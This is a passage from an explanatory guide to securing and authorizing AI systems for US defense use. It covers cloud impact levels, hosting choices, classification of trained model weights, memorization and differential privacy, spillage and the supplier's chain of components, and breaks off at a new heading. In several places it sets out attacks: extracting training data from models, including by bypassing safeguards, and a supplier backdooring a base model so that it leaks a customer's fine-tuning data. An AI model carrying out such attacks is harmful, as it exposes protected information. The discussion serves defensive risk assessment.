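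The owner can't change a rating to shorten the list of controls. CNSS requires owners to rate the harm first and then adjust the controls, with written reasons that the authorizing official must approve. An owner may remove a control if the risk it addresses doesn't exist, but not because it is too expensive or difficult. In those cases, the owner has to find a substitute or record the remaining risk.

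This matters for the drone because the committee wrote its standard sets of controls for a typical office system, with many users, general-purpose computers and a network. It also assumed that some insiders are disloyal and that skilled attackers may already be inside. The summarizer fits this description fairly well, but the drone has one job, no user at a keyboard and often no network. Its owner could store its logs on board and collect them after landing, but would lose them if the aircraft were lost.

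The committee publishes additional sets of controls, called overlays, for situations the standard sets do not cover. The summarizer needs the overlay for classified information. The drone may need the overlay for moving data between networks of different classification if its labels arrive over an unclassified radio link and go on to a Secret targeting network.

An AI system's rating can also go out of date even if the equipment stays the same. DoD recommends that teams review the system's outputs at least each time they renew its authorization, and consider whether it now handles new types of information. If analysts start loading reports from a second agency, that agency has to rate its own information, and the summarizer's code may change.

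### The cloud impact levels

An owner who wants to use a cloud service also has to match the system to an impact level. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's shared computing, defines four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). DISA merged the former levels 1 and 3 into 2 and 4 and kept the old numbers, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

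| Level | Information allowed | Separation from other customers | Who may administer the system (January 2025 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and unclassified information of low sensitivity | May share machines with any customer, including the public | Any nationality, after a basic background check |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information and other mission data | May share machines if software keeps customers strongly separated | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents |
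| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal government customers only, physically separate from all others | As for level 4, with a deeper check for staff who can reach customer data |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated, closed equipment in a building approved for classified work | US citizens with at least a Secret clearance |

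DISA's specific rules for level 5 require physical separation from customers outside the federal government, but a more general passage allows separation by software at levels 2, 4 and 5. DISA also marked the level 5 rules as under review. An owner should get a written answer on whether level 5 requires physical separation before signing a contract, because separate machines cost more than shared ones.

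The summarizer needs level 6. The scale does not apply to the drone in flight, because the drone carries its own computer. But if the supplier uses a cloud service to retrain the model for the army on photographs from earlier flights, those photographs probably belong to a national security system and need at least level 5. The drone's moderate confidentiality rating does not lower that requirement, because DISA built levels 5 and 6 for high confidentiality and high integrity together. An owner who moves to the cloud loses some of the flexibility that CNSSI 1253 gave them.

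At every level, availability depends almost entirely on the contract, because DISA checks it only against the civilian standard and expects the owner to negotiate anything more. If commanders need summaries within minutes at any hour, a level 6 authorization will not guarantee them.

### What a FedRAMP authorization leaves out

Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor checks a cloud service against a list of NIST controls so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the work. DoD accepts a Moderate or High FedRAMP authorization for level 2 without requiring its own approval. For controlled unclassified information, it requires additional controls, known as FedRAMP+.

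The Defense Department uses FedRAMP+ partly because FedRAMP's lists do not cover national security systems or classified information, and partly because the department has to choose its controls from CNSSI 1253, which civilian agencies don't use for ordinary systems. FedRAMP+ adds further NIST controls and stricter settings for controls already on FedRAMP's lists.

DISA also examines conditions beyond a list of controls. The provider must keep the data in places under exclusive US legal jurisdiction, unless an authorizing official permits otherwise, and must connect to the department's networks through guarded gateways. The service must also keep working if the department cuts itself off from the internet during a conflict or an attack. A commercial AI service could easily fail this condition, for instance if it checks each user's login through a public website. DISA does not specify how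 to test for this or how long the service must keep working, so two assessors could reach different conclusions.

A service with a FedRAMP High authorization can reach level 4 after DISA reviews its general readiness and its rules for screening staff, although some types of data require more controls. Level 5 adds controls for national security systems and restricts the service to a narrower group of customers. For level 6, the company also needs cleared staff and an approved building, which a civilian authorization does not provide.

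DISA also prohibits cloud companies from using the department's data for anything the contract does not specify, including data mining. This matters for AI services because their makers often want to use customers' questions to improve their models. A supplier could train its next model on the army's prompts only if the army agreed to it in the contract.

If a service meets the requirements, DISA grants it a provisional authorization. The authorization covers only that service, not the whole company. An AI developer that offers its language model on another company's authorized cloud gets credit for that cloud's controls, but still needs an authorization for its own service. If the army later wants a private copy in its own data center, the assessors can reuse some of the earlier evidence but must examine the new equipment and location. The system's own authorizing official then decides whether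 to authorize the complete system.

Level 6 authorization is hard for newcomers to get because it requires a clearance for the company's building, and a company can't get that clearance without a government contract that requires one. Companies with other classified contracts already have the clearance. A small AI developer will therefore probably find it easier to reach the Secret network through an established cloud company than to build its own facility.

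Even a level 6 authorization mainly concerns the service that hosts the model. It is good evidence that the summarizer's servers are fit to hold Secret reports, but it does not show whether a sentence hidden in one of those reports could change the summary. DoD therefore requires a separate security assessment of the model, which the team adds to the approval file for the infrastructure layer.

### Choosing among four kinds of hosting

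The owner can use a supplier's public service, a cloud region reserved for government customers, an isolated cloud for classified work, or hardware the armed forces control. The options differ in what the supplier can see, how new the model is, and what happens when the connection to the supplier fails.

| Hosting | What the supplier can see | Likely age of the model | If the link to the supplier fails |
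|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Prompts, answers and usage logs, within the limits of the contract | Newest available | Everything stops |
| Government cloud region | Usage logs, and sometimes content that staff can reach through their work | Somewhat older | Users lose the model if the supplier runs the region; otherwise they lose updates and support |
| Isolated classified cloud | Nothing from outside; cleared staff inside may see logs and content | Often months older | The model keeps running, but updates wait |
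| Local hardware | Only what the owner sends back | As old as the last installation | The model keeps running, unless it needs a license check |

An owner may worry most that the supplier will read the army's prompts. DISA notes that cloud staff are not normally permitted to read customers' data, but that some could access it in the course of their duties. Encryption protects stored files if the army holds the keys, but it helps less while the model is running, because an ordinary language model has to process text in readable form.

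Few figures on the age of models are public. Microsoft began offering GPT-4 on an isolated Top Secret cloud in May 2024, about 14 months after OpenAI released the model to the public. That was an early case, on a more restricted network than the summarizer's. Hegseth's order to supply new models within 30 days is meant to prevent such delays. Some delay is hard to avoid on a closed network because staff have to carry each new model across, install it and get the change approved. An older model is usually less capable, but testers have had longer to find its faults.

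The connection between the users and the model can matter more than the connection to the supplier. If the summarizer runs in an isolated cloud several hundred miles from the headquarters, the analysts can manage without the supplier for weeks, but they lose the summaries as soon as someone cuts the cable to the data center. A server in the headquarters avoids this problem, but the headquarters then has to guard, repair and patch it itself.

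At a moderate availability rating, the isolated cloud looks like the better place for the summarizer, since its analysts can work by hand during an outage. If the headquarters moves into the field and depends on an unreliable satellite link, the analysts may lose the service every day, and a local server becomes more attractive.

The drone's model has to run on board during a flight rather than in the cloud. This means more approval work for the drone's owner, because DoD requires local hardware to go through the full Risk Management Framework, while a cloud customer can build on DISA's provisional authorization.

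There is a middle option for equipment that doesn't fly. DISA allows dedicated machines in a commercial data center to count as "virtually on-premises" if they are in a locked room, cage or cabinet, the department's network extends to them, and separate machines administer them. The army gets a professional building with reliable power and cooling without sharing its computers with other customers.

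### The digital escorts

An owner can check a cloud company's location and equipment more easily than it can identify everyone who maintains the company's systems. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems.

The department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so the engineers in China did not work on the systems directly. They sent their fixes through "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances. ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the technical skill to supervise the engineers, and an escort who doesn't understand the code can't tell whether a fix hides a way into the system.

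Microsoft announced within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work, as Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025) reported. The company declined to say whether engineers in other countries would take over or whether it would keep the escorts, according to ProPublica. Microsoft had also maintained that it disclosed the arrangement to the government, but ProPublica obtained a security plan the company had submitted to the department and found no mention of foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft would not comment on the omissions.

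Hegseth first wrote that engineers from any foreign country should never have access to the department's systems. In August 2025 he announced a formal "letter of concern" to Microsoft, an outside audit of the escort program, and an investigation into whether the engineers had left anything in the code. The letter was milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract. The department also softened Hegseth's first position, telling ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers "may be deemed an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country.

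ProPublica showed that China's intelligence services had an opportunity, but did not show that they used it. The concern is still serious because Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data, and an engineer there could hardly refuse a direct request. Hegseth said that Microsoft had designed the program to comply with the contracting rules. If so, the rules were also at fault, since they allowed people to qualify by citizenship without having the necessary skills.

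In September 2025 the department changed its cloud rules. Suppliers may now use only staff from "non-adversarial countries", and escorts must be technically qualified in the system they supervise. Suppliers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the engineer and record the country of origin and the commands used, according to ProPublica. Congress put a ban into law that December. ProPublica describes it as covering anyone based in China or another adversarial country, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, written shortly before the president signed the act, describes a ban on citizens of such countries. A Chinese citizen who works in Dublin would be banned only under the second description, so a supplier should check the statute itself.

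The new rules leave global companies with fewer engineers to call on for urgent military repairs. These companies employ engineers in several time zones so that someone with the right skills is always awake when a system fails. The department evidently still values foreign support, since it restricted it by country rather than ending it.

Commercial audits would not have settled the matter, because ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 auditors can check that a company screens its staff, but neither framework limits the staff's nationality or location. The department's own approval process did contain such limits, yet top Pentagon officials said they had not known about the escorts. The summarizer's owner can reduce the same risk by asking the cloud company who can change the software, from which country, and whether the army may read the logs. The answers should go into the contract so that a false one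 has consequences.

### Commercial models on classified networks

At a White House meeting in February 2026, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, pressed AI executives to offer their models at every classification level, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which drew on Reuters reporting. OpenAI had just agreed to supply its models to genai.mil, an unclassified network for more than three million people, and Google and xAI had made similar agreements. Among these companies' chatbots, only Anthropic's Claude was already available on classified networks, where other firms hosted it.

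The negotiations were mainly about what the military could use the models for. OpenAI dropped many of its usual restrictions for genai.mil and kept some safeguards. Anthropic would not allow Claude to control autonomous weapons or carry out domestic surveillance, while military officials wanted to be free to use the models in any way US law permits. The summarizer's owner can learn from these terms what the analysts may ask the model to do, but very little about how well anyone protects the reports the analysts load.

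OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks on February 28, 2026, and described some of the technical terms. By its account, the models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices, OpenAI operates its own safety software around them, and some of its cleared staff support the work. On those terms, the summarizer could use an OpenAI model in a classified cloud, but the drone could not carry one. A supplier that operates safety software probably needs some access to the text that passes through it. The owner should ask what the cleared staff can see, because an isolated cloud may not keep the supplier out.

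The National Security Agency was considering several arrangements that August. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but did not say which companies had agreed to what. ExecutiveGov listed possible forms of access, including a service that the supplier hosts and a copy inside a government-controlled environment. These two would need quite different security terms, because in the first the agency sends its questions to the supplier's computers, and in the second the supplier hands over a copy of its model weights.

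According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 6603 of the December 2025 defense act covers the use of publicly available AI models in classified environments and calls for policies on testing standards that include performance, safety and lawfulness.

The full contracts with the AI companies are not public, so outsiders can't tell where the model weights are stored, how quickly updates arrive, or which logs go back to the supplier. The summarizer's owner works inside the department and can ask for the contract and for DISA's assessment of the hosting service. They need both, because a contract clause limiting who may read the prompts is of little use if the hosting service still lets the supplier's administrators read them.

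## Handling classified data and deciding how a trained model is classified

Officials who approve a network for Secret reports decide which computers may hold the reports, but they must still control who on that network can read each one. A trained model makes this harder because its developer may have trained it on reports that some of its users are not authorized to see.

### Clearance, need-to-know and compilation

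US classification follows the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). A limited number of officials, called original classification authorities, decide what to classify and at which of three levels. According to The IT Law Wiki, a person can access classified information only if the agency has found them eligible (usually called a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information (usually called need-to-know). An analyst with a Secret clearance who studies air defenses may therefore have no right to read an informant's reports stored on the same Secret network.

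The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that no single item reveals. A fuel order, a bus booking and a notice canceling leave may each be harmless, but together they could reveal when a unit will deploy. The department applies the same reasoning to classified items, so a collection of Secret reports can be classified Top Secret. DoD's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) requires classification authorities to record such decisions in a guide, which staff use to mark a program's information.

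Officials can list only the combinations they think of. A set of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs and even more groups of three, and the fuel order became revealing only when combined with two other items. A developer who trains a model on thousands of files creates a compilation that no official has reviewed, and any user can ask the model how two facts in it are connected. The developer also merges files meant for different readers into one set of weights, which serves every user regardless of clearance or need-to-know.

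The Pentagon is now trying AI on classification work. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the trial succeeds, the department plans to make the system its single reference for original classification decisions. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce labeling errors but could also make some errors faster. He also warned that an adversary could piece together sensitive facts from separately declassified items.

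### Two routes for the same report

Suppose an informant's report arrives on the Secret network, and only 12 of the headquarters' 200 analysts may read it. The summarizer's owner can let the model use the report in two ways.

In retrieval, the report stays in a document store. Software splits it into passages and adds them to a searchable index, along with a list of the people who may read them. When an analyst asks a question, the software searches only the passages the analyst may read and places the best matches in the model's input with the question. The model answers from these passages, and its weights do not change.

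During training, the developer's software runs each report in the training set through the model, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The developer can delete a report afterward, but its effect remains in the weights, mixed with the effects of all the others.

| Event | Report retrieved at question time | Report used in training |
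|---|---|---|
| An analyst loses permission to read it | The next search leaves it out | The analyst can still get answers that draw on it |
| Its owner withdraws it | Staff delete it from the store, index and logs | Staff retrain the model or return to an earlier version |
| An outsider copies the weights | The copy contains nothing from the report | The copy may contain parts of it |
| An official asks which reports lie behind an answer | The software can list the passages it supplied | Nobody can tell reliably |

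Retrieval lets a system rely on ordinary access control, which commercial cloud companies do well. Brian Raymond, the chief executive of Unstructured, makes this argument in The News' *Can AI protect classified data?*. His company has an interest in the approach, but the reasoning is sound, provided the software checks permissions before the model receives any text. Some products instead search with a single account that can open everything, then instruct the model to withhold what the user shouldn't see. That instruction isn't access control, because the model can fail to follow it.

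The owner also has to protect the copies that retrieval creates. Many indexes store each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal Almost As Much As Text*, recovered 92 percent of short passages exactly from such numbers, so the index needs the same protection as the reports. The logs and saved conversations, which contain the retrieved text but are often open to different people, need it too.

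Even with perfect permissions, compilation remains a problem. An analyst may be allowed to read five reports separately, while a summary that connects them needs a higher marking. Under the executive order, people who summarize classified information must carry the markings forward to the new document, and anyone who applies those markings must be identifiable by name or number. The AI summarizer can propose a marking, but an analyst must apply it and be accountable for it.

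When a model is trained on the files, access control still protects them and determines who may open the finished model. It does not work inside the model, because no weight belongs to a single report or carries a marking. A filter that blocks the informant's name would not solve the problem either. The Mack Institute, a research center at the Wharton business school, points out that a model may base an answer on classified training data without reciting it. If an analyst outside the group of 12 asks which village to search, the model could name the right one because of the informant's report, and nothing in the answer would look secret.

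Owners still have reasons to train models. Retrieval supplies facts, but it does little to teach a model to recognize a new type of launcher, and the drone can't search a document store in flight. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told The News that the choice is a catch-22, because too much data creates a security threat and too little makes the model less useful.

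*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman et al., 2024) proposes a compromise in which the developer leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each group of documents. The software then loads only the adapters that match the user's permissions. This restores access control between groups, but everyone allowed to use an adapter has access to everything in it. An army with hundreds of small access groups would also need hundreds of adapters, some with too little training data to be useful.

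### How much training data models reproduce

Researchers call it memorization when a model can reproduce passages from its training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial models would continue a book from its opening words. Without bypassing safeguards, they recovered 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3. They recovered 95.8 percent from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 percent.

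These models are old by now, and a famous novel is a poor stand-in for an intelligence report because quotations and copies of it are all over the internet. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) gives a better idea of how much memorization varies. Cooper and colleagues gave each model about 50 tokens of a book (a token is a word or part of one) and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for 42 percent of the same novel, but they found that even the largest models had not memorized most of the books tested.

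Repetition explains much of the difference. In a 2022 study, Kandpal and colleagues found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Developers can remove exact copies, but intelligence reports quote and paraphrase one another. Shilov and colleagues report in *Mosaic Memory* (2024) that a slightly altered copy can contribute up to 80 percent as much to memorization as an exact one. An informant's warning that six later reports repeat in different words may therefore be easier to extract than if it had appeared only once.

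Some evidence is more reassuring. Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested strong versions of an attack meant to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data, on models with up to a billion weights. Under realistic training conditions, the attacks scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But those models were trained on enormous amounts of text, generally in a single pass. A developer who adapts a model to military work trains it on much less text, often in several passes.

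A large model has enough capacity to store a large set of classified documents. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, based on experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion weights. If this figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes, more than the plain text of 100,000 ten-page reports. This is an upper limit, because the model's earlier training has already used much of that capacity.

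Nobody appears to have published a memorization study on a model trained with real classified reports. Civilian studies show that training documents can sometimes be recovered from a model, but they don't provide a leak rate that an authorizing official could apply to a summarizer trained on classified reports. An average leak rate is also less useful here than in commerce. A company might tolerate a model that reproduces one record in 10,000, but at a military headquarters that record could name an informant.

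### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the only widely used method that puts a mathematical limit on what a trained model can reveal about a single record. The developer adds randomness during training so that anyone who examines the finished model can't be sure whether a particular record was in the training set.

Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. Let M be the training procedure and S any group of possible results. The procedure satisfies the pure form of the guarantee if

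Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every such pair and every S. Adding or removing one record therefore changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is about 2,981.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain report was in the training set. Studying a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 73 percent. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97 percent, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. Models trained at ε = 8 often resist known attacks much better than that limit implies, but the owner is then relying on test results rather than the guarantee.

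Developers of large models normally use a slightly weaker form, with a second number, δ, that allows a very small probability of exceeding the limit. During training, their software caps how far any one record can move the weights and adds random noise to each adjustment. The noise makes the model less accurate. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with a billion weights, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorization in it, but judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

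The guarantee covers one record, so the protection depends on what the developer counts as a record. If a secret appears in k records, the factor grows to e^(kε). At ε = 1, a name that appears in ten reports has a limit of e^10, or about 22,000. To protect an informant, the developer would have to find all of that person's reports, and every report that quotes them, and treat the whole set as one record.

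Differential privacy also offers no protection against compilation. It is designed to let a model learn patterns across many records while hiding each record. If 1,000 supply messages together show that a division is moving north, a good model trained with differential privacy may learn that. The method suits hospital statistics, where the overall pattern is meant for publication and only the individual's data is private, but in military data the pattern itself can be secret.

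### The plan to train commercial models on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train models on classified data (relayed in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*). Commercial language models were already being used on classified material, including to analyze targets in Iran, but had not been trained on it. Earlier training contracts had covered older image models and commercially available data. Under the new plan, information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would become part of the models' weights.

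An unnamed defense official described several safeguards. Training would take place in accredited data centers, on a copy of the company's model. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. The department would first test how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The resulting models would be separate military versions, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

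These measures mostly keep the data from the public and from the companies. A leak to either is unlikely because the military systems have no internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*. The greater worry is leakage inside the armed forces. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, warned that a model could reveal information such as an agent's name to military users who lack the necessary clearance, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*. None of the reported safeguards addresses this risk. The department could restrict each model to people cleared for all its training data, but that would exclude many of the analysts it hopes to help.

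The starting model is also a risk, because its supplier can prepare it in advance to give up the data a customer later trains it on. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2025) demonstrated this in realistic tests, recovering up to 76.3 percent of 5,000 training questions word for word with only ordinary access to the customer's finished model. On a closed network, the supplier would still need someone inside to query the model, so a cleared insider is the more likely danger.

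The trial on satellite images could test whether the model leaks training data, as well as how accurate it is. The team could add invented records to the training set, some once and some many times, and measure how many the model later reproduces. Nothing in the public accounts indicates that the department plans this.

It is also unclear whether training on classified data has begun. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) mentioned early deployments of "military-tuned" models in September 2026, but a company can tune a model for military use on unclassified manuals. The military version of ChatGPT, which handles only unclassified information, keeps data in its own environment and does not use it for training, according to Fortune (2026).

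The plan does not necessarily conflict with the department's ban on suppliers training on government prompts. That ban, in the August 2026 instruction on software, covers only "public or DOD-external models", as MeriTalk puts it, and a military version that stays inside the department is neither. Since the ban does not apply to the summarizer, the summarizer's owner should put a similar clause in the contract. The clause should name logs, corrections and user ratings as well as prompts, because developers use all of these to improve models. It should also forbid moving the trained weights, or anything derived from them, back to the company.

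### Whether any rule classifies the weights

No public US rule appears to state how to classify a model trained on classified data. The closest recent document is a notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system. ISOO (2026) prohibits staff from entering classified information into AI systems that connect to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments without the proper accreditation. It distinguishes "open" systems, which may keep learning from their users, from "closed" ones, which don't change unless someone changes them. But it sets no separate rules for the two types and does not address what a model contains after training.

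The tailoring guide does not cover classification differences, but DoD does tell teams to document where training data came from, partly to help categorize the resulting system, and to discuss the risks of aggregating data with classification authorities and data owners. *AI Data Security*, a guide the NSA and its partners published in May 2025, advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. That helps with classifying a summary, but a model's weights are neither input nor output in the usual sense.

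Contractors often present the classification of trained models as settled. Everforth ECS, for example, asserts that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". This is a sensible precaution, and the executive order gives it some support. The order defines information as knowledge in any physical form, and says that "generating in new form" information that is already classified is derivative classification, which keeps the original markings. It is also hard to argue that a model's weights are unclassified if someone can extract a Secret report from them.

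Other parts of the order are hard to apply to a model. Staff must mark which portions of a document are classified, but nobody can divide weights into Secret and unclassified portions. They must also list the sources of a derivative document, which for a model could mean 100,000 reports. When there is significant doubt about which level applies, officials must choose the lower one. An official who can't tell whether a Top Secret report left any trace in a model has such doubt, but the more cautious choice is the higher level.

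Under strict inheritance, one Top Secret report in a set of 50,000 Secret ones makes the whole model Top Secret, and the analysts who use the summarizer lose access to it. If officials instead classify a model by what testers manage to extract, a better attack next year could show that the classification was too low. Inheritance seems the safer starting point, because overclassifying a model causes inconvenience that officials can correct later, whereas they cannot undo a leak.

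A model's owner can ask the original classification authority for a written decision on how that model is classified. DoD's classification manual lets the authority record an urgent decision in a memorandum and add it to the classification guide within a year. The request should list the training sets, their classification levels, any limits on who may read them, and the results of memorization tests. If the training data includes British or other allied reports, the American official can't decide alone, because the government that supplied the information remains its classification authority.

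### Moving models and data between networks

A model trained only on unclassified data can move up to a Secret network fairly easily. Staff carry it across on approved media or send it through a cross-domain solution, a gateway that checks what passes between networks of different classification. The main concern in this direction is tampering, so staff can verify a digital signature and confirm that the file matches the one the supplier sent, though neither check shows that the supplier's original was sound.

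Moving a model to a lower network is much harder. When staff release a document from a Secret network to a lower one, a reviewer reads it and software searches it for forbidden words. A reviewer can't read several gigabytes of weights, and a word search of them would find nothing even if the model could reproduce a whole report. Gateway filters can check the format of a weights file but not what information the weights hold. In practice, a model trained on Secret data will usually have to stay on the Secret network.

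This matters most for the drone. Training its image model on secret photographs of a new launcher might make it more accurate, but the model's weights may then reveal something about the photographs, and some drones will crash in enemy territory. The army would have to protect each drone as a classified item or accept the possible loss. It may be better to ask the owners of the photographs to declassify a selection, or to have artists build synthetic images from facts that officials have cleared for release. The resulting model may be somewhat less accurate, but the army could accept losing it to the enemy.

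The same restriction applies to data generated while the system is in use. If the summarizer gets a Secret report wrong, the supplier's uncleared engineers can't see that report. Staff can instead write an invented report that causes the same error and send it to the engineers, provided a reviewer agrees that it reveals nothing classified.

### Cleaning up after spillage

Spillage occurs when information reaches a system or person not cleared to hold it. NIST's control for responding to it, IR-9, requires staff to identify the information, isolate the affected system, remove the information and look for other systems it has reached. DoD's recommendations for developing AI models list five incident-response controls, but not IR-9. The owner should check the list of controls from CNSSI 1253 as well as the tables in DoD's guide.

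Suppose someone mistakenly marks a Top Secret report as Secret and loads it into the summarizer's document store. If the summarizer uses retrieval, the cleanup is tedious but familiar. Staff remove the report's contents from the store, index, logs, backups and any summaries that used it, and find out who read them.

If the developer has also trained the model on the report, deleting the file does not remove its effect on the weights. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that adjust a model to suppress chosen material without retraining it from scratch. But Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models still kept an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge after unlearning with methods meant to preserve general usefulness. The figure rose to 83 percent when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision,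 a routine way to fit a model on a smaller computer. A model that passed its test on a server could therefore fail the same test after an engineer shrinks it for a laptop.

Removing one item from the training data can also expose another. Borkar and colleagues (2025) removed some people's personal details from a training set and retrained the model. The new model sometimes reproduced other people's details that the earlier one had not. The owner would have to repeat all the memorization tests on the new model, not just those for the deleted report.

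The reliable fix is to return to a version of the model saved before the report entered training, then retrain without the report. This takes a few hours for a small adapter and perhaps weeks for a large model. It is possible only if the developer saved earlier versions and recorded which reports went into each. Otherwise, the owner can move the model to a Top Secret network and treat it as Top Secret from then on, or destroy it.

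Civilian regulators have also required companies to delete trained models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete customers' photographs and the face-recognition models it had built from them. In commercial contracts, vendors more often promise only to delete the customer's files, usually within a set number of days. A data owner who accepts that wording has no right to have the model's weights deleted.

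### Destroying the weights at retirement

When a system is retired, DoD requires its owner to dispose of the model's weights, data, test results, containers (software packages that run the model) and web applications. On local hardware, the owner follows the NSA's manual for destroying storage devices, which means grinding solid-state drives into particles of about two millimeters. In a cloud, the customer can't grind up the provider's drives, so staff destroy the encryption keys to make the stored files unreadable. That works only if the provider never stored the weights unencrypted and every copy of the keys is gone.

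Finding all the copies of a model is harder than destroying them. A model in service for three years may exist as dozens of saved versions, smaller versions for other computers, adapters, and backups at a second site. A smaller model trained on its answers may hold some of the same secrets under a different name. The owner needs to record each copy when someone makes it, because a later scan won't reliably find a renamed file or identify a model trained on another's answers.

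The drone's record will probably never close, since some aircraft will have gone down where nobody can recover them. One copy may also be worth keeping, because if investigators later examine a strike that relied on the drone's labels, they may need the exact weights to find out why the model mistook a bus for a troop carrier. The owner should decide before retirement who keeps that copy, at what classification and for how long.

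## Checking the supplier, the components and the model files

Every copy of a model on the owner's list comes from a supplier's delivery, so the owner also has to find out who the supplier is and what went into it. DoD wants the approval file to include the model's acquisition source and training background alongside the scan and test results. It also expects teams to review the supply chain again when a supplier releases new functions.

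### Who owns the supplier

US officials check suppliers for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company that wants a clearance for its building must declare any foreign holder of 5 percent or more of its shares, any foreign directors and any debts to foreign lenders. If a foreign owner could influence the work, the government may still clear the company once the company sets up barriers, such as a board of US citizens that keeps the owner away from classified contracts. FOCI without such barriers is called "unmitigated".

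The summarizer's supplier, or the cloud company that hosts its model, has probably been through this process because it works on a Secret network. The drone's supplier may not have, but the drone's owner can ask it for the same declarations and compare them with company registers. Investment funds often don't publish who their investors are, so the owner has to rely partly on what the supplier declares.

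Whoever controls a supplier can affect a model's performance or bias, and that control may change over time, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NCSC-NZ's edition of guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) revised with the NSA and other agencies. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report any sale of the company. US ownership doesn't guarantee that the department will accept a supplier, since in 2026 it used supply-chain powers against Anthropic, a US developer.

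### Hardware and software libraries

In the defense act for fiscal 2020, Congress barred the Defense Department from buying drones that use Chinese flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras or gimbals. The list did not include the separate computer that runs an image model, so the drone's owner should ask where that came from too. AI chips come with their own drivers and firmware, the low-level software that operates them. NCSC-NZ recommends accepting only signed drivers and firmware and turning on verified boot, which stops a computer from starting software that lacks a valid signature. The owner can check those settings on a sample aircraft, but can't see inside the chips and has to rely on purchase records for those.

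For software, the supplier can provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components and the components inside them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) calls identifying components the starting point for most cybersecurity programs. If someone finds a flaw in an image-processing library, the drone's owner can quickly check the SBOM to see whether the aircraft carries the affected version.

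*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and partners including the NSA, added a digital fingerprint for each component to the entries expected in an SBOM. The document creates no new requirements, so any obligation has to come from elsewhere, such as the department's August 2026 software instruction or a particular program. Contractors interested in Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, will need component-level lists throughout their supply chains, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

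An owner can verify much of an SBOM by scanning the delivered software and comparing the results. Tools can then check each component's version against databases of known vulnerabilities, but those databases contain only flaws that someone has already reported. NCSC-NZ describes a 2024 attack in which a published AI library was altered to install cryptocurrency-mining software on users' machines. It doesn't name the library, but the description matches Ultralytics, an image-recognition library that the drone's supplier could easily have chosen. A database check on the day of release would not have flagged the bad version, because nobody had reported it yet.

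### What an AI bill of materials adds

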